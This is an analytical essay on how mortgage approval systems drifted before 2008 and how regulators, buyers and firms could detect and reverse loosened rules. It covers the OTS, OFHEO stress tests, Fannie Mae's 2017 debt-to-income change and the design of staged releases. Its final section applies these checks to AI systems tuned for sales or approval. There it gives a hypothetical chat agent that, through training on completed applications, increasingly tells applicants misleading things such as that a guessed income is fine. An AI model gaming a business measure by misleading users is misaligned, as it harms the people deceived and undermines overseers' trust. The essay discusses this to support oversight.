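Another internal review, in September 2008, tested 25 loans in which investigators had confirmed fraud. The bank had sold 11 of them to investors after the confirmation. With so few loans tested, the share of all such loans that the bank sold could easily have been anywhere from 25 to 60 per cent, but even one sale means that the control had failed. The reviewers found no systematic process to prevent these sales.

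The bank's supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), also found more than 500 serious deficiencies between 2004 and 2008, but it took no public enforcement action over the bank's lending in those years. The bank's fees made up 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's income, which gave the OTS a reason to stay on good terms with it. John Reich, the agency's former director, blamed the bank's failure on the housing collapse and on a run in which customers withdrew $16.7 billion in September 2008. The run explains when the bank failed, but not why the OTS left lending problems unresolved for four years.

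An overseer reviewing a current system should therefore ask for old findings as well as new ones. Suppose reviewers raised 40 serious findings over three years and managers marked 36 as closed. The overseer can retest ten of the 36. If four are still unresolved, the 90 per cent closure rate is poor evidence that the problems were fixed.

### Buyers, insurers and rating agencies

Loan buyers could compare loans from many lenders, which no single lender could do. According to the FCIC, analysts at Fannie Mae found one person in a pool of securitised loans who had bought many properties while claiming each time to own only one. Each application might have looked fine by itself, but matching names across the pool revealed the false claims without any need to judge income or house values.

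But buyers had little reason to share what they found. When Fannie Mae discovered that First Beneficial Mortgage had sold it fraudulent loans, it made the company buy them back. First Beneficial then resold them to Ginnie Mae, a government agency that guarantees mortgage securities. Fannie Mae had not warned Ginnie Mae and later paid restitution to the government. A repurchase protects the buyer that demands it, but unless someone reports the fraud, the lender can sell the same loans to another buyer.

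Mortgage insurers had the strongest financial reason to inspect the systems, because they paid part of the loss on the loans they covered. The complaint about Montebello shows that they could recognise a bad source of loans. But a borrower could avoid mortgage insurance by taking out a second loan for part of the price, so many of the riskiest loans never reached an insurer.

The rating agencies saw data on a great many loans but had no duty to open the loan files. They relied on the arranging bank's figures, so they could not detect an invented income or an undisclosed second loan. They could still have compared predicted with actual defaults by lender and year. That would have shown that their models were becoming less accurate, although probably not soon enough to stop the 2006 loans.

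### Supervisors and the lenders they could not reach

In May 2000, years before the crisis, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a bulletin on model validation. It advised banks to document each model, have people independent of its developers test it before use and at intervals afterwards, and have auditors confirm these steps. A bank that followed this advice would probably have noticed when a model began to underpredict defaults.

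The bulletin did not apply to New Century, which was not a bank, or directly to Washington Mutual, which the OTS supervised. According to the FCIC, the Treasury's financial crimes unit reported in November 2006 that brokers subject to no federal standard or oversight originated two-thirds of new mortgages. State agencies licensed many independent lenders and brokers, but the agencies' powers and resources varied widely.

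Fraud reporting had the same gap. Banks had to report suspected crimes to the Treasury by filing suspicious activity reports, but New Century and Ameriquest, another large subprime lender, did not have to. Chris Swecker, an assistant director of the FBI, asked legislators to require reports from every lender, without success.

Even lenders that had to report possible fraud often did not. Countrywide's mortgage staff made about 20,000 internal referrals of possible fraud in 2007, but the company filed fewer than 3,000 reports. Many of the referrals may have been harmless. At Bank of America, however, OCC examiners sampled loans and found internal referrals that the bank had never reported, and all of them met the legal standard for reporting. The OCC then made the bank improve its process. A reviewer can run the same test on any firm by sampling internal complaints and checking what happened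 to each.

Darcy Parmer, a former fraud analyst at Wells Fargo, told the Commission that the bank had funded at least half the loans she flagged, over her objections. This is one employee's account, but the bank's records could confirm or refute it. Lenders need a similar record for every approval model, showing how often the business funded loans after a reviewer objected and how those loans performed.

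### The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

A 1992 law required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to hold enough capital to survive ten years of severe conditions. To calculate how much they needed, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which regulated both companies until 2008, estimated their losses in a stress test. It used its own default model, which it had fitted to mortgage records from before 2000.

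In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen examined how this model handled 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, the companies' main product. They found that OFHEO never updated the model or its estimated weights while the rule was in force, and that the assumed fall in house prices was too mild. Each problem led OFHEO to underpredict losses and the capital needed to cover them.

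The two errors also compounded each other. In this invented example, the companies hold $100 billion of mortgages and lose 30 per cent of the balance on each default:

| Default model | House-price scenario | Predicted defaults | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Mild | 2 per cent | $0.6 billion |
| Updated | Mild | 4 per cent | $1.2 billion |
| Old | Severe | 4 per cent | $1.2 billion |
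| Updated | Severe | 8 per cent | $2.4 billion |

A regulator that fixed only one of the errors would still predict half the true loss. Anyone checking a stress test therefore needs to examine the scenario and the model separately.

OFHEO had written the model into a regulation, so changing it required a formal rule-making. This protected the companies from arbitrary changes and let outsiders see how the test worked. But it also kept the model the same while the companies' loans changed. A rule could avoid this by setting a procedure for updating the model, for example by requiring the regulator to refit it every year and publish the old and new predictions side by side.

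In July 2008 OFHEO's director, James Lockhart, said that both companies had adequate capital. Two months later the government took them over. Lockhart had long argued, fairly, that Congress had given his agency less power to demand capital than bank supervisors had. But OFHEO could have compared its model's predictions with actual defaults at any time, without new legislation.

### What the housing department looked for

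The US Department of Housing and Urban Development set the two companies' housing goals, and the 1992 law also required it to review their underwriting guidelines for discrimination. Around 2000, the department began examining whether Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector treated minority applicants fairly. A scorecard can disadvantage a group even without using race as an input.

Such a review can miss objective drift. Suppose a system approves 60 per cent of one group and 75 per cent of another, and managers loosen the cutoff until it approves 80 and 88 per cent. The gap shrinks from 15 points to eight, which looks like an improvement to a reviewer who checks only approval rates. But if the newly approved borrowers have a default risk of 15 per cent, many of them will lose their homes. The department could have used much the same data to compare defaults with predictions in each group,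 which would have tested for both problems.

It also had a conflict of interest. It wanted more loans to lower-income households and set the targets for them, so it was poorly placed to question whether the software had become too generous.

### Warnings at the time, and the regulators' defence

Richard Brown, chief economist of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), warned in March 2005 that the boom was starting to look credit-driven and could end badly if credit or economic conditions worsened. In 2006 the mortgage insurers' trade group, whose members included MGIC, warned bank regulators that poorly underwritten loans could do damage well beyond the lenders that made them. The insurers had a commercial reason to complain, because they were losing business to second loans, but they also had long experience of paying for defaults.

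Federal Reserve officials discussed mortgage risks at a meeting in June 2005 and could not agree on whether houses were overpriced. According to one presentation, the national mortgage system "might bend but will likely not break". Donald Kohn, later the Fed's vice chairman, had argued that no central bank can observe everything that drives prices, so any judgement that prices are too high is very uncertain. Fed economists thought most homeowners had enough equity to withstand even a large fall in prices.

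The first of these arguments is reasonable. Forecasting house prices is hard, and a regulator that warns of a bubble too early can do real harm. The argument about equity is weaker, because it relies on an average, while defaults come mainly from owners who owe more than their house is worth. Suppose nine owners each owe $40,000 on a $100,000 house and a tenth owes the full $100,000. If prices fall by 20 per cent, equity still averages more than 40 per cent of the houses' total value, but the tenth owner owes $20,000 more than the house is worth.

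Bank supervisors could also say that the worst lenders were outside their control, as John Dugan, who headed the OCC, argued to the Commission in 2010. This is a good defence for New Century's loans, but it doesn't cover Washington Mutual or the banks that bought loans from independent lenders. None of these arguments explains why so few people checked incomes, retested old findings or compared predictions with results, since none of those checks required a forecast of house prices.

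### Bank guidance on models

After the crisis, the Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote fuller guidance on model risk, which the Fed issued as SR 11-7 in April 2011. Its central idea was effective challenge, meaning criticism from people with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. The agencies also expected banks to review each model at least once a year and to compare its predictions with outcomes.

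On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the FDIC replaced it. They also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge, validation and the comparison of predictions with outcomes, but is looser in several ways.

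| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences of ignoring it | Examiners could cite it when they criticised a bank | Not following it does not by itself lead to criticism |
| Banks in view | All sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its importance |
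| Fixed rules with no statistical basis | No explicit exclusion | Excluded |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies can still act against a bank that breaks the law or runs its models unsafely. The guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank that depends heavily on complex models. In its own announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI.

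There are sensible reasons for the change. A small bank with a simple, stable model may gain little from testing it every year, and examiners can turn guidance into a checklist. But a bank could now neglect validation for years and face no criticism until the neglect caused a problem that an examiner could call unsafe. In mortgage lending, that problem may not appear until several years after the loans were made.

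The exclusion of fixed rules raises more concern about drift. A scorecard counts as a model, but a cutoff, a variance or a housing-goal boost is normally just a rule. In the earlier example, a looser cutoff more than tripled expected defaults, but a validator who compared predicted with actual defaults would still have passed the scorecard. The agencies advise extra analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. A careful bank could treat a looser cutoff as such an extension, but it isn't required to.

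In November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems, covering uses such as credit decisions (OCC, 2026). Following an executive order, it uses the term "super intelligence" for what earlier rules called artificial intelligence. The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure, however simple the technology. By that logic, a simple rule that approves thousands of loans deserves more attention than an elaborate model that helps staff draft letters. That is the right priority for approval systems, but the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

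State supervisors have also prepared for these inspections. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers in September 2026. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, including many below the $30 billion line. It is less clear whether examiners can act on what they find. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged federal regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

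### Proof that the borrower can pay

The most important legal change since the crisis is the ability-to-repay rule, which applies to the loan itself. Since January 2014, it has required most US home lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that the borrower can afford the payments. The lender must consider income or assets, employment, existing debts, credit history, the payments on the new loan and on any second loan it knows about, and the other costs of the house. It must verify the key facts with reasonably reliable records from third parties.

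A payslip or tax return would have exposed the earlier borrower who overstated income to get under a lender's debt-to-income limit. The rule sets no general debt-to-income limit, so another lender could still make the loan if it could defend its judgement.

Borrowers can sue over a violation and, in a foreclosure, can raise it against whoever owns the loan. Loan buyers therefore have a reason they lacked before 2008 to check the files. Lenders get the strongest protection for a "qualified mortgage", which can't have certain risky features. Since October 2022, most such loans have qualified for full protection if their interest rate is less than 1.5 percentage points above a market benchmark. This test replaced a 43 per cent limit on the debt-to-income ratio.

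The interest rate is a useful sign of risk when lenders price loans carefully. But in a boom, competition and optimism can push down the rates on risky loans, so a loan may qualify because lenders have underestimated its risk. The lender must still consider and verify the borrower's income and debts, so the old stated-income loan is unlikely to return among owner-occupiers.

The rule has two gaps that are easy to see from the pre-2008 record. It generally doesn't cover loans for rental property, so a lender may have to check less when the borrower is an investor. It also requires lenders to count only the second loans they know or have reason to know about, so they could miss one that is well hidden.

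A related federal rule bars lenders from paying loan officers more for a loan with worse terms for the borrower. It would probably prohibit the incentive Countrywide once gave its staff to steer people into expensive loans. But lenders may still pay loan officers by volume, so the rule doesn't remove the main incentive to approve risky borrowers.

### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the EU

Nonbank lenders now make most US mortgages, and the bank guidance does not cover them. Many sell their loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, which can set requirements for these lenders by contract. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the two companies, issued guidance on their AI in 2022 that covers data, monitoring and model drift, according to National Mortgage Professional's *AI Governance in Mortgage Banking*.

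Freddie Mac was the first to set requirements for lenders. Its *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) announced a governance framework for AI and machine learning, which has been in force since 3 March 2026. Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* describes the framework as more prescriptive than Fannie Mae's, with detailed duties on governance, audit and security.

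Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) requires lenders to have written policies on AI risk and a named owner who reviews them at least once a year. Lenders must also hold their vendors to rules at least as protective. If Fannie Mae asks, a lender must promptly disclose what AI it uses, how and why, and what safeguards it has. The requirements took effect on 6 August 2026, and Fannie Mae updated them in October.

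Fannie Mae's right to question lenders is the most valuable part of the rules, because it could ask hundreds of them the same questions and see whether many had loosened the same setting at once. The other requirements are mostly about policies. A lender could meet them with a named owner for its model, an annual review and a vendor contract in good order, even if its defaults were running at three times the predicted rate.

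Quality control requirements, which are older, may do more to catch bad loans. Freddie Mac already expects lenders to run a quality control programme. Under the same bulletin, lenders must use trends in fraud to choose extra loans for review and update their quality control policies at least once a year. A lender that dissolved its quality department, as New Century did, would have trouble meeting these terms, though it could still sell loans to private investors with looser requirements.

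The European Union's AI Act classes most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers will have to manage risks, test accuracy, control data quality and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Lenders that use such a system will have to monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and assess its effect on people's rights before first using it. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

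The logs could help catch repeated submissions if they record every attempt, but the six-month minimum for keeping them is too short to test predictions of default. A lender that wants to compare predictions with two-year results has to keep its records much longer.

### Which failures the rules would catch now

The verdicts below assume that lenders follow the rules and that someone enforces them.

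| Failure before 2008 | Most relevant rule now | Would it catch the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders accepted stated income without proof | Ability-to-repay rule | Yes, for most loans to owner-occupiers |
| Borrowers hid second loans | Ability-to-repay rule | Sometimes, if the lender had reason to know |
| The scorecard underpredicted default | Bank model guidance | Probably at a large bank that follows it; no duty at most nonbanks |
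| Managers loosened cutoffs, variances or boosts | None aimed directly at these settings | Probably not, while the scorecard looks accurate |
| Managers removed or overruled quality findings | Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's lender requirements; bank guidance on independence | It would be harder to close the department, but still possible to ignore its findings |
| Pay rewarded approval volume | Loan officer pay rule | No, because volume pay is still legal |
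| Many lenders loosened together and pushed up prices | None that binds an individual lender | No, unless a regulator or a shared system's owner looks across lenders |

A lender like New Century would have a much harder time running its old business today, mainly because it would need proof of borrowers' income. State regulators and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can also examine nonbank mortgage lenders, though the bureau has cut back its examinations since 2025. But if such a lender sold its loans only to private investors, no rule in the table would clearly have stopped Morrice from removing the quality results from performance tracking.

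Overseers can close part of this gap through contracts. A bank that funds a nonbank lender, or an investor that buys its loans, can require the reviewers to send it their quality reports directly. It can also reserve the right to stop purchases if the lender cuts the review budget. If New Century's buyers had held such rights in 2005, they could have learned of the seven unsatisfactory ratings well before the defaults affected them.

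## Releasing a looser rule safely

A firm that only tightens its rules will refuse many people who would have repaid. Some loosening is therefore right, and an overseer has to tell it apart from drift. In July 2017, Fannie Mae updated Desktop Underwriter to accept more borrowers with high debts. Fannie Mae explained its reasons beforehand, a researcher later measured the results, and the company reversed part of the change within 18 months.

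### The limits above 45 per cent

Desktop Underwriter's scorecard estimates a loan's risk and compares it with a cutoff, and a set of eligibility rules can then block a loan that the scorecard approved. One of these rules set the undisclosed limits that Rahman describes for applicants with debt-to-income ratios above 45 and up to 50 per cent. Even with the scorecard's approval, most of them also needed savings worth 12 months of payments and a loan of no more than 80 per cent of the home's value, according to Fannie Mae's July 2017 commentary, *Desktop Underwriter Version 10.1*.

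Fannie Mae had added the limits on debt-to-income ratios in December 2009, partly because it did not trust the ratios in its own data. Lenders had often miscalculated incomes or missed second mortgages, so many recorded ratios were too low. Suppose 4 per cent of borrowers with a true ratio of 40 per cent default, and 10 per cent of those with a true ratio of 55 per cent. If 30 of every 100 borrowers recorded at 40 per cent really have a ratio of 55 per cent, the default rate for the group recorded at 40 is 5.8 per cent. The scorecard is then based on a gap of 4.2 percentage points between the two ratios instead of the true six, so it gives a high ratio too little weight. Adding a blunt limit on the ratio partly corrects for this.

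By 2017 the data had improved. Fannie Mae reported that random checks found defects in under 1 per cent of loans from 2012 onwards. Its analysts refitted the scorecard, which now gave more weight to a high ratio. Fannie Mae then removed the two limits and left the cutoff unchanged.

Two of its example loans show the effect. Both borrowers have a ratio of 48 per cent, and the old limits blocked both. The first has a credit score of 740, a 20 per cent down payment and six months' savings, and now qualifies. The second has a score of 660, a 10 per cent down payment and no savings. The old scorecard alone would have approved that loan, but the new one does not.

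### Justified change or drift?

Fannie Mae could identify the problem that had led to the limits and had evidence from random file checks that the problem had shrunk. It also tightened one part of the system while loosening another, which a firm that only wanted volume would have little reason to do.

Other facts look more like drift. In April 2017 the companies' regulator, the FHFA, had ordered them to drop such limits, in line with its efforts to widen access to credit (FHFA Office of Inspector General, *An Overview of Enterprise Debt-to-Income Ratios*, 2019). The change also matched the limit at Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's main competitor. Wider access is a legitimate aim, but neither an order nor a competitor's rule is evidence that the added loans are safe.

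The weakest part of the case was the data on the borrowers Fannie Mae was about to accept. Before 2009 it had bought many loans with high debt-to-income ratios, but the recorded ratios were unreliable. After 2009 the ratios were more accurate, but most borrowers above 45 per cent had to have large savings and down payments. Fannie Mae therefore had few records of borrowers with accurately measured high ratios and small savings and down payments. It said it had adjusted for this selection, but only new loans could test the assumptions behind the adjustment. Freddie Mac had bought loans in this range without either requirement since 2010, though with a stricter scorecard, so its records were probably the best guide available.

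That was enough evidence to justify a trial, but Fannie Mae instead applied the new rules to all new applications from the weekend of 29 July. Its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 10.1* (2017) forecast more approvals but gave no default rate.

### Approvals and defaults after the update

Rahman obtained confidential records of how applications fared in Desktop Underwriter. For applicants with ratios between 45 and 50 per cent, the share of positive recommendations jumped from roughly 50 to 90 per cent, level with that of other applicants.

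Because a recommendation to approve does not always lead to a loan, Rahman compared approval rates across counties. Lenders in some counties had put most of their 2016 applications through Desktop Underwriter, while lenders in others had used it much less. Approval rates in the two groups had moved together before the update, then rose more where lenders relied more on the system. The estimated rise is 5 percentage points for a county wholly reliant on it. Since 46 per cent of loans went through the system in 2016, that implies an overall rise of about 2.3 points, from a starting rate of about 73 per cent.

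The 5-point figure is a little high. Fannie Mae had found that only 3 to 4 per cent of recent applications passed the scorecard but failed the limits, so removing the limits could not directly have added more than that. Rahman suggests that some borrowers above 50 per cent reduced their ratios to get under the maximum. If so, the update changed what people applied for as well as who passed.

Approvals rose more in places with fewer loan officers per applicant, where a refused borrower was less likely to get help from a person. They also rose more in counties with a higher share of non-white applicants.

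Rahman tested whether the update added risk by comparing Fannie Mae loans made in the seven months before and after it. If the new borrowers were riskier, the share who fell 90 days behind within two years should have risen more for loans with ratios above 45 per cent than for those with ratios of 40 to 45 per cent. The estimated difference was 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

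Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024), in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, report a similar result for a different programme. In 2016 the Federal Housing Administration began to let software approve some borrowers with low credit scores and high debts who had previously needed a human underwriter. Lending to them grew substantially, with little change in default risk.

### What the delinquency test could miss

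Rahman's estimates cannot rule out a rise in the delinquency rate of about 0.3 percentage points. The average rate was only 1.3 per cent, so the affected loans could have been almost a quarter riskier without the test detecting it.

The last loans in this test reached their second anniversary just before the pandemic, so pandemic relief, which let many borrowers postpone payments, did not hide the risk. That relief would complicate any longer follow-up.

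Rising house prices are a bigger problem, as they were before 2007. Rahman looked separately at areas where unemployment grew fastest and found no extra delinquency there either. This is useful evidence about lost income, but not about lost income combined with falling house prices.

The study also adjusts for credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, which is the right way to isolate the effect of the debt-to-income ratio. But the update also let in borrowers who combined a high debt-to-income ratio with a small down payment, and the adjustment removes some of the risk that this combination added. A second test, which uses each county's overall delinquency rate, found no rise either, but the affected loans were too small a part of the total for a modest increase to stand out.

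The study is good evidence that the first borrowers let in did acceptably well in a strong economy, but much weaker evidence of how they would have done in a slump.

### The surge and the partial reversal

Fannie Mae had expected a slight increase in loans with debt-to-income ratios above 45 per cent. These loans made up 6 per cent of its purchases in 2016, and would have made up about 10 per cent if every application that failed only the old limits had become a loan. According to the FHFA Office of Inspector General, the actual share reached 19 per cent in the last quarter of 2017 and 26 per cent by mid-2018. Freddie Mac's share roughly doubled to 18 per cent, largely because more than half of the loans it bought had gone through Fannie Mae's software.

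Rising interest rates and house prices also contributed to the surge by pushing up payments relative to income. So did a drop in refinancing, which usually involves lower ratios. Because Fannie Mae had released the update to everyone, it had no group still under the old rule for measuring how much of the surge came from the market.

The mix of loans also changed. Among Fannie Mae's purchases with a debt-to-income ratio above 45 per cent, the share with a down payment of less than 5 per cent rose from 0.5 per cent in early 2017 to 7.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2018. The share with credit scores below 680 rose from 8.5 to almost 14 per cent. In early 2018, five of the six private mortgage insurers said they would stop covering loans that combined a debt-to-income ratio above 45 per cent with a credit score below 700.

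Fannie Mae tightened the scorecard in March 2018 because of the profile of the loans it had received, not their defaults, according to its *DU version 10.2 coming March 17* (2018). Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fannie Mae Updates DU After Surge in High-DTI Loans* (2018) reported that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had already securitised $52.9 billion of loans in this range in the six months to the end of 2017, 73 per cent more than in the previous six months.

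A second tightening followed in December. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 10.3* (2018) cites rising interest rates, less refinancing and smaller down payments. Borrowers with ratios above 45 per cent who refinanced to take out cash now needed six months' savings, half the old requirement. A year later, *Calabria Touts Reduced Risk Levels Under His Leadership* (Hollier, 2019) reported that the share of loans above 43 per cent had dropped sharply, though lower interest rates probably helped.

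In January 2019 Fannie Mae said that these loans were performing as well as it had forecast or slightly better, while Freddie Mac said they were performing worse than loans with lower ratios. Both statements can be true, because riskier loans are expected to default more often. The useful comparison is therefore with the forecast, but Fannie Mae had not published one.

The 2018 changes corrected the part of the original update that had gone further than expected and kept the rest, so they don't prove that the update was a mistake. The higher limit has lasted. The St. Louis Fed's *What 30 Million Applications Reveal about Mortgage Denial Thresholds* (2026) finds that in 2024 refusals began to rise steeply at a ratio of 50 per cent, rather than at the often-quoted 43.

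### The end of the minimum credit score

Fannie Mae introduced a minimum credit score of 620 in the same month of 2009 as the savings and down-payment limits. It dropped the minimum for new applications starting 16 November 2025. Its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.0 November Update* (2025) says a minimum standard based on the scorecard's own credit factors replaces the 620 minimum. Bill Pulte, the head of the FHFA, called the change a "small or nothing deal for underwriting", according to Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*.

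An overseer can test that description by rerunning past applications without the minimum. But the count of added loans can be far too low once lenders and borrowers respond to the change, as the 2017 surge shows, so the overseer should repeat the test on new applications every month.

Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025), which confirmed the change, also widened lenders' protection from liability for some debts that borrowers had not disclosed. If defaults rise, it will be hard to tell whether lower scores or less careful checks caused the increase. The first two-year results will not be available until late 2027.

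Schwartz and Threadgill (2024), in *Enhancing the Credit Risk Assessment to Provide Greater Certainty in Lending*, say that Fannie Mae may update its risk assessment up to four times a year from 2025, compared with once or twice before. At that pace, it could make eight updates before the loans approved under the first are two years old. The same paper lists tightenings in 2020, 2022 and 2023, so not every change has loosened the standards.

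### A staged release

A firm can loosen a rule in a way that lets it find out whether it was right:

1. Before the release, write the expected number of added loans and their expected default rate in the change log.
2. Apply the new rule to a random share of applicants.
3. Choose a comparison group of loans made in the same months.
4. Set the results that will end the trial and restore the old rule.

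The firm should randomly assign each borrower, rather than each submission, to the old or new rule. Otherwise, a broker whose client fails under the old rule can resubmit the application until it is assigned to the new one. Assigning by borrower won't show how brokers would change their applications in response to the new rule, because they can't tailor applications to it. To measure that response, the firm can randomly assign whole lenders or branches, though it will need more loans because those from the same branch tend to be similar.

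It is better to compare the loans added by the looser rule with loans of the same estimated risk that the old rule already allowed. People refused under the old rule have no loans to default on, so they can show how the change affects approvals but not defaults. Comparing all loans under the two rules is also a poor test, because the added loans may be too few to change the overall default rate much. If they are 4 per cent of the total, they would have to default at a rate of 27 per cent to raise the overall rate from 2 to 3 per cent.

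### How many loans, and how long

Suppose the comparison loans default at a rate of p₁ and the added loans at p₂. The number of loans needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 follows from the conventional choices of a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference of this size.

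| Default rate, comparison loans | Default rate, added loans | Loans needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 4 per cent | 1,100 |
| 2 per cent | 3 per cent | 3,800 |
| 2 per cent | 2.5 per cent | 13,800 |
| 1.3 per cent | 1.6 per cent | 24,900 |

The last row is close to the difference that Rahman's study could not exclude.

A large lender can make 3,800 loans quickly, but it then has to wait 24 months for their outcomes. At 10,000 loans a month, it will have made 240,000 before it can judge the first month's. Suppose 2,000 of each month's loans would be approved only under the new rule. The lender could apply the rule to everyone, or to a random quarter of the affected applicants and pause after 4,000 of these loans until their outcomes are known.

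| | Release to everyone | Random quarter, then wait |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 4,000 added loans | 2 months | 8 months |
| Two-year results complete | After 26 months | After 32 months |
| Added loans made by then | 52,000 | 4,000 |
| Extra defaults if the rate is 3 per cent instead of 2 | 520 | 40 |
| Applicants refused in the meantime whom the new rule would accept | None | 60,000 |

If each default costs $80,000, the trial saves about $38 million when the new rule is bad. But when the rule is good, the trial turns away 60,000 people, nearly all of whom would have repaid, and many will go to a competitor. Few firms would accept that tradeoff, and it isn't obvious that they should.

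### Signals that arrive sooner

The practical answer is to start small and widen the release as earlier evidence comes in.

| Signal | Typical wait | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and mix of added loans | Weeks | Reliable about who is coming in, but shows risk only through the scorecard's own estimates |
| A second scorecard run on the same loans | Weeks | Useful when the two disagree; agreement proves little if both learned from similar data |
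| Random file checks | One to three months | Good for false incomes and debts, but not for honest borrowers who are overstretched |
| Insurers or buyers pulling back | Months | They have money at stake, but may have other commercial reasons |
| Early payment default | Three to six months | Good for fraud and loans that were never affordable, but not for job losses or falling prices |
| Serious delinquency after 12 months | A year | The closest to the final result, but rare |

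Freddie Mac used the second of these checks in 2018. It found that many of the riskier loans it had bought on Desktop Underwriter's approval would have failed its own system, and it gave some lenders a tool to identify such loans before selling to it. The FHFA and Fannie Mae observed that some of the loans that failed then went to Fannie Mae instead. A firm that loosens a rule should therefore monitor whether its competitors are tightening their rules.

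Outsiders can now also do some checking. Sinnock (2026) reports in *BofA* that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have released internal metrics that help predict delinquencies, though Bank of America thinks investors will still need other measures.

Judging a looser rule by early defaults saves time but requires more loans. If a quarter of two-year defaults happen in the first year, two-year default rates of 2 and 3 per cent become 0.5 and 0.75 per cent after 12 months. Telling those apart takes about 15,600 loans in each group, four times as many as the two-year test. After one year, a trial of 4,000 loans can reveal a very large rise in defaults but not a moderate one.

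Suppose the lender applies the rule to a quarter of affected applicants for six months, to half for the next six, and then to everyone. After 24 months it will have made 33,000 added loans instead of 48,000. If the early signals miss the problem, this schedule avoids less than a third of the bad loans. Its main value is the chance to stop after 3,000 loans if an early signal reveals a problem.

### Limits that trigger a reversal

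The first limits should cover volume and mix, because those figures are available first. Fannie Mae's count of blocked applications implied that loans with debt-to-income ratios above 45 per cent would make up about 10 per cent of the total. If Fannie Mae had set a limit of 15 per cent, the fourth-quarter share of 19 per cent would have triggered a review before most of the insurers pulled back. The firm should also write down what it will do when a limit is exceeded. For example, it could return to the old rule for new applications until someone outside sales has explained the excess.

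A limit on defaults applies later. With 4,000 added loans and a forecast default rate of 2 per cent, the firm expects 80 defaults, with a standard deviation of about nine. It could investigate at 98 defaults and reverse the rule change at 107. If the true rate is 3 per cent, it should see about 120 defaults and will probably cross the second limit. Before blaming the rule, it should check the comparison group. If that group also has 120 defaults instead of the expected 80, the economy is the likelier cause, and the firm may need a stricter cutoff for everyone.

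The limits also need to allow for repeated checks. If a firm tests the results every month for two years and reverses the rule the first time they pass the usual 5 per cent threshold, its chance of abandoning a sound rule is much higher than 5 per cent. Wider limits for the interim checks, such as three times the typical variation, reduce that risk.

Reversing a looser rule can also take longer than the announced date suggests. Fannie Mae's tightening in March 2018 applied only to new applications, and lenders could resubmit older ones under the 2017 version until the weekend of 8 December. A firm should decide before releasing a looser rule whether a reversal will cover applications already in progress, since brokers who expect a reversal have a reason to open as many files as they can beforehand.

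## Applying the checks to AI systems tuned for sales, engagement or user approval

Before 2008, people loosened mortgage systems by changing settings, entering false figures and removing reviewers, while the scorecard usually changed little. AI systems can drift in all of these ways, and also through training, because developers now often train models directly on a business measure such as sales, time spent chatting or users' ratings. The mortgage record is direct evidence about settings, inputs and reviewers, but only an analogy for drift through training, so evidence about that risk needs to come from AI systems.

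### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target, which is now known as Goodhart's law. Wall Street's willingness to buy New Century's loans, for example, was some evidence that they were sound until lenders began making loans mainly to sell them.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes several ways this can happen. The measure and the goal may be only loosely related, so a basketball coach who picks players by height alone will get some who can't play. Optimizing for the measure may also push a system into conditions where that relationship no longer holds, often with little warning. A model fitted to predict defaults on cautious loans can fail this way once lenders use it to justify much riskier ones.

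El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from optimizing a measure depends on how common extreme gaps between the measure and the goal are. If they are very rare, pushing harder on the measure eventually becomes useless. If they are more common, pushing harder can do harm. A lender that prefers high stated incomes will at first mostly pick well-paid people, but among the very highest stated incomes it may mostly pick people who invented a figure. An overseer should therefore read the cases that score best on the target, as well as a random sample.

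### How training can do the loosening

Suppose a lender uses a chat agent to help people complete mortgage applications. In 1 per cent of conversations the agent says something misleading, for example that a rough guess at income is fine. Applicants in those conversations finish the application 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for everyone else. Each month the developer trains a new version to imitate only the conversations that ended in a completed application.

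Misleading conversations are 1.5 times as likely to be completed, so they are over-represented in the training data. If each new version reproduces the mix it learned from, the odds of a misleading line grow by half every month:

| Rounds of training | Conversations with a misleading line | Completed applications |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 6 | 10 per cent | 42 per cent |
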